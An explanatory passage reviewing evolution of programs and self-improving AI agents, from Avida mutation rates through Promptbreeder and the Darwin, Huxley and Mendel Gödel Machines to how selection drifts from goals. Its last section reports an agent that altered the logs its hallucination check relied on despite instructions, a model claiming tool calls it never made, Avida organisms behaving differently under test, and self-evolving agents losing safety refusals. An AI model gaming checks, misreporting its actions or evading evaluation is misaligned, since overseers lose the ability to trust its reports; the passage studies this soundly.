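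Warriors with similar scores may also use different strategies. Those that win most of their battles must beat many of the same opponents, so their scores look alike even if they win in different ways. Two warriors that each defeat 80 per cent of opponents must have at least 60 per cent of all opponents in common as victims, whereas two that each defeat 28 per cent may have none. The same language model also wrote every variant, so its tendencies could have made the runs more alike. Repeating the experiment with several unrelated models, and comparing what the champions do in memory as well as which opponents they beat, would help separate these explanations.

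## What changes when the means of variation are inherited too?

In most of the systems described so far, the experimenter decides how variants arise, by setting a mutation rate, writing a crossover routine or prompting a language model. Programs do not inherit this method, so they cannot pass on a better one. If they did inherit it, the method could also mutate and spread, and selection might improve how variants arise as well as the programs themselves.

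Selection acts only indirectly on an inherited rule for making variants. The rule doesn't benefit the program that carries it, and it spreads only if it produces offspring that both do well and inherit the rule.

Suppose two lineages start with equal numbers. Programs in lineage A leave 1.1 copies each per generation and never improve. Programs in lineage B start with 1.0 copies each, but B's way of making variants raises that number by 1 per cent every generation. After t generations, the ratio of B to A is

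1.01^(t(t − 1)/2) / 1.1ᵗ

By generation 10, B copies faster than A, but its share of the population has fallen from 50 to 38 per cent. It returns to half around generation 20 and reaches 98 per cent by generation 40. An experimenter who kept only the leading lineage at generation 10 would therefore discard the one that later takes over. If B had started as a single program among 99 of type A, it would usually have died out before its advantage appeared.

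The reward for a better rule of variation is noisy as well as late. Suppose one rule produces an improvement in 1 of every 1,000 offspring and another in 2 of every 1,000. If each rule produces 100 offspring, there is a 74 per cent chance that neither will produce an improvement. The harm from variation, by contrast, appears at once, because most mutations that affect fitness reduce it.

### Mutation rates in Avida

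The simplest inherited rule is a mutation rate. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) tested whether selection in Avida would find a good rate. Each population started with 3,600 identical programs of 100 instructions that could only copy themselves. The environment rewarded 77 logic tasks, doubling a program's running speed for each one it performed.

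To find the best mutation rate, Clune and colleagues ran 50 populations at each of 15 fixed rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per copy, for about 15,000 generations. Final fitness was highest at about 4.6 mutations per copy. Fewer than 1 per cent of copies are exact at that rate, so a particular sequence could stay above the error threshold only if it copied more than 100 times as fast as its mutants.

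They then gave every program its own mutation rate, which changed slightly in about half of all copies. Populations at the best fixed rate had ended with a typical fitness 48 doublings above the ancestor's. Populations with inherited rates reached only 15 doublings if they started at 10 mutations per copy, and 4 if they started at 0.001. In those that started high, the rate fell to the best value and then kept falling. In those that started low, it rose for a while but stayed at less than a hundredth of the best value.

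Clune and colleagues showed why by running contests between programs with a mutation rate of 4.6 and otherwise identical programs with a lower rate. Programs that never mutated won all 50 contests in fewer than 40 generations, although they could never improve. Programs with rates of 1.0 and 2.2 also won every time, in fewer than 800 generations. In the fixed-rate runs, the lowest rate gave the highest fitness for the first 50 generations, and 4.6 took the lead only from about generation 230. A lineage with the best long-term rate therefore tends to disappear before that rate leads to higher fitness.

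Clune and colleagues suspected that the delay came from fitness valleys, where a program has to get worse before it can get better. They tested this in a simpler world. Each program had ten instructions of two types, and its fitness depended only on how many of one type it contained. Every 300 generations, the environment switched between favouring and penalising that type, so there was always something to adapt to. An outside routine copied the programs.

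With no valley or a narrow one, the inherited rates settled near the best fixed rate, and populations did slightly better than at that fixed rate. With wider valleys, the best fixed rate rose, but the inherited rates fell and ended up far below it. The fall reinforces itself, because a lower rate makes programs less likely to cross the valley, and the longer wait gives still lower rates more time to spread.

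To check that the wait was responsible, they ran contests between the best rate for one landscape, 0.24 mutations per copy, and a rate of 0.06. When all the programs started on the near side of the valley, the lower rate took over in 24 of 250 contests. When one program with the higher rate started on the far side, the lower rate never took over. Even a success rate this low mattered, because every change of season brought a new wait and so another chance for lower rates to spread.

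The programs in these experiments reproduced without crossover, which made the test favourable to high mutation rates. Crossover can separate a beneficial mutation from the high mutation rate that produced it, and the rate then no longer spreads with the mutation.

Selection sometimes favours larger changes. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes Earl and Deem's simulation of protein evolution, in which large rearrangements came to dominate single mutations when the environment changed faster or more drastically. But when Clune and colleagues used environments that changed in the standard version of Avida, mutation rates still evolved too low. They concluded that on difficult problems an experimenter will often do better to fix a high mutation rate than to let it evolve.

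### How evolvability can evolve

Programs can also inherit better ways of varying without carrying an explicit rule for how to vary. In genetic programming, the blocks of code already in a population determine which variants crossover can produce. *The Evolution of Evolvability in Genetic Programming* (Altenberg, 1994) treats these blocks as replicators. How fast a block spreads depends on its "constructional fitness", which is higher if adding the block to a program is more likely to raise that program's fitness. Constructional fitness is different from the average fitness of the programs that already contain the block.

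Suppose crossover inserts each of two blocks into 100 programs. The first block improves five of them and the second improves one. If only the improved programs reproduce, the first block gains five carriers for every one the second gains. Crossover will then pick up the first block more often, and a larger share of new variants will be improvements. This selection is less delayed than selection on mutation rates, because a block spreads as soon as the program that received it reproduces.

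Altenberg also found that programs may shift from innovative to conservative code as a population matures, likely in part because improvements become rare, so a block of code spreads better by doing no harm than by occasionally helping. The unused code that protects bloated programs is an extreme case of conservative code. To counter the shift, Altenberg proposed "soft brood selection", in which each pair of parents produces several offspring and only the best one joins the population.

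Van Belle and Ackley (2002), in *Code Factoring and the Evolution of Evolvability*, observed evolvability increasing in an experiment. Populations of 1,000 programs had to approximate y = A sin(Ax), and A took a new random value every five generations. In one version, each program had a separate function that its main code could call. A program could therefore calculate A in one place and use it twice, so adapting to a new value required changing only that place. In the other version, each program was a single tree.

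Over 1,000 generations, the programs with a separate function recovered faster and faster from each change in A. The single trees improved little or not at all. By the end, 36 of the 100 runs with a separate function had a correct program with the shortest possible main code, and nearly all of these kept A (or 1/A) in the separate function. When A never changed, only 2 of 100 runs produced the ideal design at any point.

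The advantage vanished when the target was y = A sin(Bx), with A and B changing independently, because there was no longer a repeated value to store in one place. Selection therefore improved evolvability when programs repeatedly needed the same kind of change and a flexible design helped within five generations. High mutation rates failed in Avida because their benefits took much longer to appear. The flexible design could also help without ruining most of a program's offspring.

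### Programs that build their own offspring

A more ambitious approach is to evolve the whole procedure for making variants. In his 1987 thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Schmidhuber argued that a learning system should both solve each problem and improve the strategies it uses to solve it. Schmidhuber (2020) writes in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn* that the thesis applied genetic programming to itself to evolve better methods of genetic programming, with higher levels improving the methods used below them. He called this meta-evolution. The thesis also included a small self-extending language, but Schmidhuber conceded that the results showed no concrete case of self-reference and that the available computers were too weak to make one likely.

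Keeping the levels separate can require a very large number of program tests. If testing one method takes 25,000 program tests, comparing 1,000 methods takes 25 million, and comparing 1,000 ways of improving those methods takes 25 billion.

Autoconstructive evolution avoids the extra levels by having each program both solve the problem and build its own offspring. The programs replicate themselves, but the experimenter still scores them on the problem. *Genetic Programming and Autoconstructive Evolution with the Push Programming Language* (Spector and Robinson, 2002) describes one such system, Pushpop, which Spector introduced in 2001. Its language, Push, keeps each type of data on its own stack and treats code as one of those types, so a program can edit code as easily as it adds numbers. An instruction that lacks the data it needs does nothing, which keeps random programs from crashing.

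Pushpop programs produced potential children while they were being tested, and could choose mates and borrow their code. According to *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* (Spector, McPhee and colleagues, 2016), Pushpop solved only fairly simple problems, such as finding the formula 5x² + x − 2. Its solutions were also often hard to understand, because programs could depend on others in the population.

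### Why cloning ends evolution

Pushpop did not allow a program to produce an exact clone of itself. Without this rule, a reasonably good program that cloned itself would soon fill the population with identical descendants, which could produce only further clones. In the Avida contests, too, programs that never mutated always won. An outside routine could mutate the clones, but there would then be less selection pressure on programs to evolve their own ways of producing variation.

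A trivial change is enough to satisfy a ban on exact clones, so Spector and colleagues used a stricter rule in their 2016 system, AutoDoG. To produce a child, AutoDoG runs one of two parents with both parents' genomes available to it. The parent's instructions can copy, delete, duplicate or randomise genes. AutoDoG then mates the new child with itself several times to produce temporary offspring. These must differ from one another and from the child, though not all by the same amount from the child. If the child fails this test, AutoDoG replaces it with a random program, or with an empty one if the random program fails too.

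Spector and colleagues acknowledge that passing this test does not guarantee that a program's descendants will differ in how they vary their own offspring. The system also helps preserve variety by choosing parents with lexicase selection. For each choice, this method puts the test cases in a new random order, keeps only the programs that do best on the first case, then keeps the best of those on the next, and so on. A program that does very well on a few unusual cases can therefore become a parent even if its average score is poor.

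### What autoconstruction solved

AutoDoG's main test was a beginner's programming exercise. Given a string of text, a program had to print it with every space replaced by a line break and return the number of characters that were not spaces. AutoDoG solved this in 5 to 10 per cent of runs. No earlier autoconstructive system had solved a problem this hard, but the best ordinary genetic programming had succeeded about half the time.

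Spector and colleagues compared one successful AutoDoG run with one successful ordinary run to see whether the methods of variation had evolved. They counted the edits needed to turn each parent's genome into its child's. In the ordinary run, the number stayed below about 200. In the AutoDoG run, half the children were fewer than 20 edits from their parents, but others were nearly 2,500 edits away, and the distances formed clusters that appeared and disappeared. Programs in some families grew steadily longer, while those in one family shrank almost to nothing and died out. The eventual solution descended from a random program that entered in generation 91, after another program's child failed the diversity test. Two runs cannot show how often a random newcomer founds the winning lineage, or whether evolved methods of variation caused the success.

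Spector and Moscovici (2017), in *Recent Developments in Autoconstructive Evolution*, reported much better results after three changes:

- Programs could call ready-made operations for mutating and combining whole genomes.
- After a program built its child, the system deleted some of the child's genes at random. Spector and Moscovici called this "entropy".
- The choice of parents favoured younger lineages.

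With all three changes, 15 of 20 runs solved the same exercise within 300 generations, and all 20 did so by generation 628. This rivalled ordinary genetic programming. With the first two changes, the system also found three solutions to a string-comparison problem that ordinary genetic programming had never solved despite many attempts.

Entropy changes what selection favors. A lineage that only copies itself loses genes every generation, so a lack of variation is now an immediate disadvantage. The first program to solve the string problem added genes when building its children at a rate of about 0.092, close to the deletion rate of 0.1, so it had apparently evolved a rate that roughly balanced the losses. But these were early results, and people had designed the operations that the programs called. The programs evolved only how to combine those operations and how often to use them.

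### Promptbreeder

Language models let researchers write a rule for variation as an ordinary sentence. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolved prompts for PaLM 2-L, a Google language model. Each member of a population of 50 usually had two task prompts, with instructions for answering questions, and a mutation prompt, with instructions for rewriting a task prompt. A mutation prompt could be as simple as "Make a variant of the prompt."

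The system repeatedly paired members at random and scored their task prompts on 100 training questions. It then replaced the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. In the basic form of mutation, the model received the mutation prompt M followed by the task prompt P, and its reply became the new task prompt:

P′ = LLM(M + P)

The model could rewrite mutation prompts too, using a further prompt H:

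M′ = LLM(H + M)

H was a fixed instruction to the model to "summarize and improve" the instruction that followed. The system applied each new mutation prompt to a task prompt immediately, so the next contest gave some evidence of its value. This shortened the delay, but selection was still indirect, because a mutation prompt had no score of its own and spread only when its member's task prompts won. The system also swapped in a task prompt from another member 10 per cent of the time, so a mutation prompt could gain or lose from a task prompt it had not helped produce.

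On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Promptbreeder's best prompt scored 83.9 per cent without worked examples. That prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION". OPRO, a method from the same year with one fixed mutation prompt, had scored 80.2 per cent. On a hate speech recognition test, an evolved pair of long prompts scored 89 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a simple handwritten one.

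The comparison with OPRO cannot isolate the effect of inherited mutation prompts, because the two methods differed in other ways. Fernando and colleagues therefore removed the self-referential parts of Promptbreeder one at a time, and performance fell in nearly every case. But the most useful part was the varied rewording of the task description before selection began. Selection also had little time to improve the mutation prompts. A typical run of 20 to 30 generations produced 500 to 750 new members. Only two of the nine equally likely mutation methods wrote new mutation prompts, so each run produced roughly 110 to 170 of them.

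Promptbreeder could change the wording of its prompts but not the program that used them. Later systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) let an agent edit its own code, including code it uses to make further edits.

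## How do AI agents that rewrite their own code evolve?

Promptbreeder used a language model to mutate sentences, and other systems use one to mutate programs. The model can use a program's scores and earlier attempts when it proposes a change, so variation is informed instead of blind. If the model edits the program that directs it, the system modifies itself.

### Language models as mutation operators

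*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to evolve programs. The user supplies an initial program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs a program and returns a score. The system draws a parent and several other programs from an archive and gives them to the language model with their scores. The model replies with an edit, which specifies a passage to find and its replacement. The system applies the edit, runs the evaluator and stores the new program if it looks promising.

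AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49, which nobody had improved on for such matrices in 56 years. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent.

AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from its models, whereas its predecessor FunSearch used millions. AlphaEvolve also improves with better models, but FunSearch did not benefit from larger ones. The two systems differ in other ways, so this comparison does not show how much informed mutation helps.

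Calls to a model take a lot of compute, so AlphaEvolve can evolve a program that searches for an answer instead of evolving the answer itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the evolved program can then search on a large scale with relatively little compute.

The programs that AlphaEvolve evolves do not write their own successors. One of AlphaEvolve's results sped up the training of the language model it runs on, but people gave it that problem.

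### From proof to testing

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is useful. It starts with a program for acting in its environment, a set of axioms, and a program that searches for proofs. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, what the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function that defines success and takes computing time into account.

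The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now leads to higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. Because leaving the code alone would let the machine keep searching for a better rewrite, the proof also shows that waiting is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber therefore calls the change globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function.

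The machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful. It may fail to find a proof because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

This requirement rules out most changes that an engineer might make to an AI agent, meaning a language model together with the code that gives it instructions and tools. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a new testing tool might help an agent in one set-up and hinder it in another, depending on how its model was trained. They replaced the proof with a test on a sample of tasks. Testing is practical, but it cannot guarantee that a change will help on other tasks or lead to further improvements.

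A Gödel machine also has only one current version, so it does not evolve in the sense used here. Zhang and colleagues keep many versions of their agent, and some versions leave more successors than others.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each cycle begins by choosing a parent from the archive at random, with a probability proportional to

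w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the share of test tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solved 50 per cent of its tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solved 30 per cent and has none gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become a parent.

Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement. The parent then makes this change to its own code to produce a child.

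The child first attempts 10 tasks, which test whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, a child that solves over 40 per cent of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts a further 140. The archive keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, however low its score.

An agent that loses the ability to edit code can no longer produce a successor, like an Avida program that loses its copying loop. Even with informed variation, only 51 per cent of the children in the main experiment kept the ability.

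Agents can edit their prompts, tools and workflow, but not the language model's weights. They also cannot change the benchmark, the archive's rules, the formula for choosing parents or the step in which o1 proposes improvements.

### What the archive and self-editing contributed

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 cycles on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of issues to resolve in real Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, made all the edits and attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks.

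| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive hurt performance the most, because one bad edit then handicapped every later agent. Even the best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents. As in the evolution of EQU in Avida, a change that lowered the score could still lead to a better program.

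Self-editing helped too, since scores were lower when the starting agent made every edit. But a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for a run with the same number of cycles but without self-editing or without the archive. The full run probably cost more partly because it tested more working agents, and testing each one on 60 tasks cost about $350.

Chance also inflates the highest score. The 38.0 per cent on Polyglot came from a small subset of tasks. On the full benchmark, the same agent solved 30.7 per cent and the starting agent 14.2 per cent. An agent that would solve 35 per cent of all tasks will typically score about 7 points too high or too low on a sample of 50. Choosing the highest scorer from dozens of agents favours those that were lucky, and the agents may also have adapted to those particular tasks.

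Some of the improvements carried over to other models. The best SWE-bench agent could view selected lines of a file, make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best one. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the starting agent. The best Polyglot agent raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent.

### Which agents have the best descendants?

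The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that agents which solve more coding tasks also make better edits to themselves. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing each agent's own score with the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. For SICA, another self-improving coding agent from 2025, it was 0.44 and 0.27. An agent's own score therefore accounts for only about 8 to 20 per cent of the variation in its best descendant's score.

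Noise may explain part of this result, because a score based on a few dozen tasks measures ability imprecisely, which weakens any correlation. But the result also fits the problem of indirect selection, in which a lineage that makes better changes can start out behind.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The score is the share of all the clade's tests that were passed. Suppose agents A and B each have three children, and every agent takes 10 tests. A passes 6 and its children pass 4, 3 and 3, while B passes 4 and its children pass 6, 7 and 7. A does better than B on its own tests, but A's clade has passed 40 per cent of its tests and B's has passed 60 per cent. The system is therefore more likely to choose B as the next parent.

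The clade measure correlated with the best descendant's score at 0.78 and 0.63. To avoid circularity, Wang and colleagues excluded the branch containing that descendant. They also proved that knowing exactly how well each clade will eventually do would be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions, provided that only the final agent's score matters, tests are repeatable and proofs use no resources. The system can only estimate how well each clade will do, so the proof does not show that its choices are optimal.

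It also divides its tests among agents differently. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. By this rule, 800 tests are enough for about 55 agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives each working agent 60 tests, so 800 tests would cover only about 13. Wang and colleagues compared the systems after 800 tests each, using the same starting agent and newer language models than in the 2025 experiments.

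| System | SWE-bench subset | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | stopped by errors | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

On the SWE-bench subset of 60 tasks, the Huxley machine's agent solved 34 and the Darwin machine's solved 32. This difference is too small to show that the Huxley machine finds better agents. Its savings in computing time are much larger, though they come partly from running tests and edits in parallel.

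A longer run used 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and raised GPT-5 mini's score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. On tasks from a related benchmark not used in the run, the score rose from 34.8 to 40.1 per cent. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, scored 39.6 per cent on those tasks with the same model.

### Learning from other agents

An edit in these systems usually starts from one agent's failure on one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the Huxley machine's method of choosing parents and added two kinds of edit that use more of the archive. In one, an agent compares its attempts at two tasks to find a weakness they share. In the other, an agent that failed a task studies how an agent from another lineage handled it.

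The second kind resembles crossover because it can pass a trait between lineages, but it doesn't transfer code. The agent reads a record of what the other agent did and writes its own version. This avoids a common problem with crossover, where code that works in one program fails in another.

Liu and colleagues give a simple argument for why comparing failed tasks should help. Suppose a failed task depends on five parts of an agent, one of which is faulty. A random guess finds the fault one time in five. If a second task fails because of the same fault and the two tasks have only two parts in common, the chance rises to one in two. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this, but they assume that the comparison narrows the search. They also set the size of the advantage by hand in their simulations, so only experiments with real agents can show whether it exists.

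In those experiments, the Mendel Gödel Machine raised the Polyglot score of a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent. The evolved agent reached 96.9 per cent when Liu and colleagues switched its model to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These newer models are much stronger than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, so comparing their scores with its 30.7 per cent is a poor way to judge the method. Group-Evolving Agents, another system from 2026, takes sharing further by evolving agents in groups whose members pool their experience.

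### Making the improver editable

All the systems above depend on people's decisions about how agents should propose changes, and on the overlap between solving coding tasks and editing code. If the task were writing poetry, an agent that wrote better poems would not necessarily be better at editing its own code.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put two agents into one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. The meta agent can read the archive's code and scores and decide what to change. The language model, the tasks and the scoring stay fixed, as does the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

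On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine. Over five runs of 80 cycles, their median score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent. Making the improver editable therefore brought no visible advantage in coding, where the original already had a suitable handwritten improver.

The difference was larger on other tasks. In five runs of 100 cycles, hyperagents learned to predict whether a conference would accept a research paper and to design rewards for training a simulated robot. Their median score on unseen papers was 71 per cent, compared with zero for the original Darwin Gödel Machine and 59 per cent for a version that people had adapted to these tasks. The difference between hyperagents and the adapted version was not statistically significant.

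The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. Guessing "accept" or "reject" in the right format would score around 50 per cent, so much of the gain could come from fixing the format.

Zhang and colleagues then tested meta agents from these runs directly. They froze each one and gave it 50 attempts to produce a good agent for the new task of grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Scores started at zero, and the median gain was 63 points. The median gain was zero for the original meta agent and for those from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine.

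Transferring only the meta agent, the code that makes changes, gave a gain of 62 points, while transferring only the task agent gave 10. Most of the improvement was therefore in the meta agent, which now recorded scores over time and kept notes on which changes had worked and why. But the grading task began with a format error, so the test partly measures how reliably a meta agent gets past that error.

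### Has improvement begun to accelerate?

A system's score can rise without the system getting better at improving itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the score rose even when the starting agent, unchanged, served as the editor for every edit. A better editor may speed up progress only once. Self-acceleration requires improvements to the editor that make further improvements to it come faster.

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence that agents get better at editing code when they edit themselves. On SWE-bench, 51 per cent of children could still edit code with self-editing, compared with 32.5 per cent when the starting agent made every edit. Final scores were also higher with self-editing, but neither result shows that the rate of improvement kept rising. The Huxley machine used less computing time and the Mendel machine scored higher, but these gains are not evidence of acceleration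 either, because people designed the new methods.

The frozen hyperagents provide the best evidence of faster improvement, because every improver had the same task and number of attempts. A longer experiment, in which the meta agents could keep changing themselves for 200 cycles, found no clear lasting benefit from earlier experience. Agents with that experience reached 64 per cent on mathematics grading and those without it 61 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Gains were also small when the task agent was already good. A run that started from an existing grader raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent.

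Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. A more direct test would freeze the improver at several points in one long run and give each version the same new task, starting agent and budget. If the system were accelerating, later versions would produce larger gains, and the gains would grow by more each time. The test would need tasks on which agents score well below 100 per cent, since that ceiling can hide acceleration.

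### What self-editing cannot extend

There is also a mathematical limit to what self-editing can achieve, however long it continues. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, considers yes-or-no problems that a system can solve for every possible input. A fixed program can simulate a self-editing one by following its instructions as they change, even if the self-editing program rewrites the part that makes its edits. A self-editing system can therefore solve only problems that some fixed program with the same outside resources could already solve.

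For example, Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly in every case whether a given program will ever stop. Lu's result means that a program cannot gain this ability by editing itself. Access to a language model does not help, because a fixed program can simulate the model. Only outside information that no program could compute might extend the set of solvable problems.

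The limit does not prevent practical improvement. Lu gives the example of an agent that stores the answers to more and more inputs, so it can answer a growing number of them quickly without extending what is computable. A fixed program that could solve a problem in principle might also be undiscovered or take too long to run. The gains on SWE-bench and Polyglot are all practical improvements of this kind.

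Lu also examines when an agent can know that a rule it has learned is correct. Suppose each input is three bits, and the correct answer is 1 when exactly one of the first two bits is 1. The correct answers for 110, 101 and 011 are 0, 1 and 1. A program that returns the third bit gets all three right but fails on 100. If the agent knows that the answer always depends on whether some fixed set of bits contains an odd number of 1s, testing 100 as well would be enough to identify the rule. Without such knowledge of the possible rules, passing a finite number of tests cannot prove that a program will be right on every input. Lu proves that no general procedure can find a sufficient set of tests from the code of the candidate programs alone, even when there are only two.

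## Does selection keep a system on the goal it was given?

Imposed selection has to use a score as a proxy for the goal. The Darwin Gödel Machine favours agents that solve more benchmark tasks, but its users want agents that are good at programming in general. Selection acts only on the score, so it moves a population towards the goal only to the extent that higher-scoring programs also meet the goal better.

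### How scores and goals part

The Price equation shows how far that is. Suppose programs leave copies in proportion to their score s, and copying is exact. If g measures how well a program meets the intended goal, one generation of selection changes the two averages by

Δs̄ = Var(s) / s̄  
Δḡ = Cov(s, g) / s̄

Selection alone cannot be expected to lower the average score, because the variance in scores is never negative. But selection that raises the score can also move the population away from the goal, if the covariance between the score and progress toward the goal is negative.

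Suppose a program should handle ten kinds of input, and the experimenter has one test for each kind. A program's score is the number of tests it passes, and the goal is the number of kinds it handles correctly. Early in the run, two programs handle four kinds and two handle six. At this point the two numbers are equal for each program, and one generation of selection raises both averages from 5 to 5.2.

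Later, every program handles eight kinds, and no small change can solve the other two. A variant then appears that stores the expected answers to three tests. It passes all ten tests but handles only seven kinds, because one stored answer has replaced working code. When the variant makes up half the population, the average score is 9 and the average number of kinds handled, which measures the goal, is 7.5. In the next generation, the average score rises to 9.11 and the average number of kinds handled falls to 7.44. Once the variant has taken over, the averages are 10 and 7, and an experimenter who recorded only the score would have seen steady progress and missed the decline.

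A system can lose its goal because the score is flawed. A population can also change in traits that nobody scores, and a behaviour can spread from agent to agent without any agent being copied.

### Flawed scores

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts, chosen from 90 submissions, by researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. Lehman and colleagues judge that the most common surprise is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. The contributors had long experience, but a collection of surprises can't show how often the scores used for selection fail to match the intended goal.

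Correcting a flawed score can introduce a new flaw. In one project, a researcher tried to evolve simulated creatures that jumped, scoring each by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. The researcher then changed the score to the height reached by the block that had started lowest. Creatures evolved with a heavy top on a long pole, and they tipped over so that the foot of the pole swung into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times as high, but they still did not jump.

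Evolved programs can also exploit regularities in a test that the experimenter never noticed. In another project, neural networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison, but the experimenters always alternated the two. The successful networks ignored the objects and simply switched between eating and not eating. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

In Avida, programs evolved to behave differently under test. Charles Ofria wanted to study robustness to mutation without letting copying speed increase, so Avida measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose, because the organisms had evolved to stop copying under test while copying quickly everywhere else. Making the test conditions resemble the normal ones helped, but some organisms then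 used their faster methods only part of the time, and some of these passed by luck. Because the test removed only mutants that copied faster during it, selection favoured mutations that increased speed only outside it, and the organisms did not need to understand that they were being tested.

Something similar happened in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The language model sometimes reported using a tool that it had never run, and Zhang and colleagues set the system to evolve agents without this fault. An automatic check scored each agent out of 2 from its logs. One agent reached 1.67 through real improvements. Another reached 2 after only two modifications without fixing the fault. It had changed the records that the check relied on, although it had been instructed not to. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found such behaviour more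 often when they left it visible.

### Traits that nobody scores

Selection does not change a trait that has no covariance with the score. The trait can still change by chance or through the transmission term, which is the average change between parent and copy. An AI agent's tendency to refuse harmful requests may have no covariance with a score that counts only completed tasks.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined agents that improve by changing one of four parts: the model's weights, a memory of past tasks, a set of tools, or the workflow that organises their steps. The paper uses "misevolution" to mean that such changes cause unintended harm. To measure safety, the team gave agents harmful requests before and after the changes, and mostly used other AI models to judge the responses. They used one benchmark, a set of 160 requests for malicious software,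 to test changes to three of the four parts.

| Part that changed | System | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Absolute Zero Coder, 7 billion parameters | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Model | Absolute Zero Coder, 14 billion parameters | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| Memory | SE-Agent | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The Absolute Zero models, built on language models from 2024, train on coding problems that they generate. On a broader set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe responses from four of them fell by only 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the test.

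The workflow result may not require any change in the model. AFlow tries out workflows and builds on those that score well. The winner here made three separate attempts at each task and then chose one. Shao and colleagues found that the choosing step tended to pick more detailed answers, which could be more harmful. A simpler cause is that three attempts are less likely than one to produce only refusals. If each attempt independently had a 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8 per cent of the time, close to the measured 5.6 per cent. This calculation is approximate, because attempts by one model at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent.

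For tools, the study measured the rate of unsafe behaviour rather than a fall in safety. Agents made a tool for one task and were then given a similar task where security mattered. Across eight models, they acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average.

Most such changes are not drift in the sense used here, though researchers sometimes call them that, because drift would make some agents safer and others less safe. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested seven models on three benchmarks after the agents had stored experience from harmless tasks only. The rate of unsafe behaviour rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, it rose from 37 to 51 per cent on a set of harmful web tasks. When the team replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of equal length, the rate was 38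 per cent, so longer input did not cause the rise. The stored experience described how to complete tasks but never when to refuse one. In the Price equation, the consistent rise looks like a biased transmission term.

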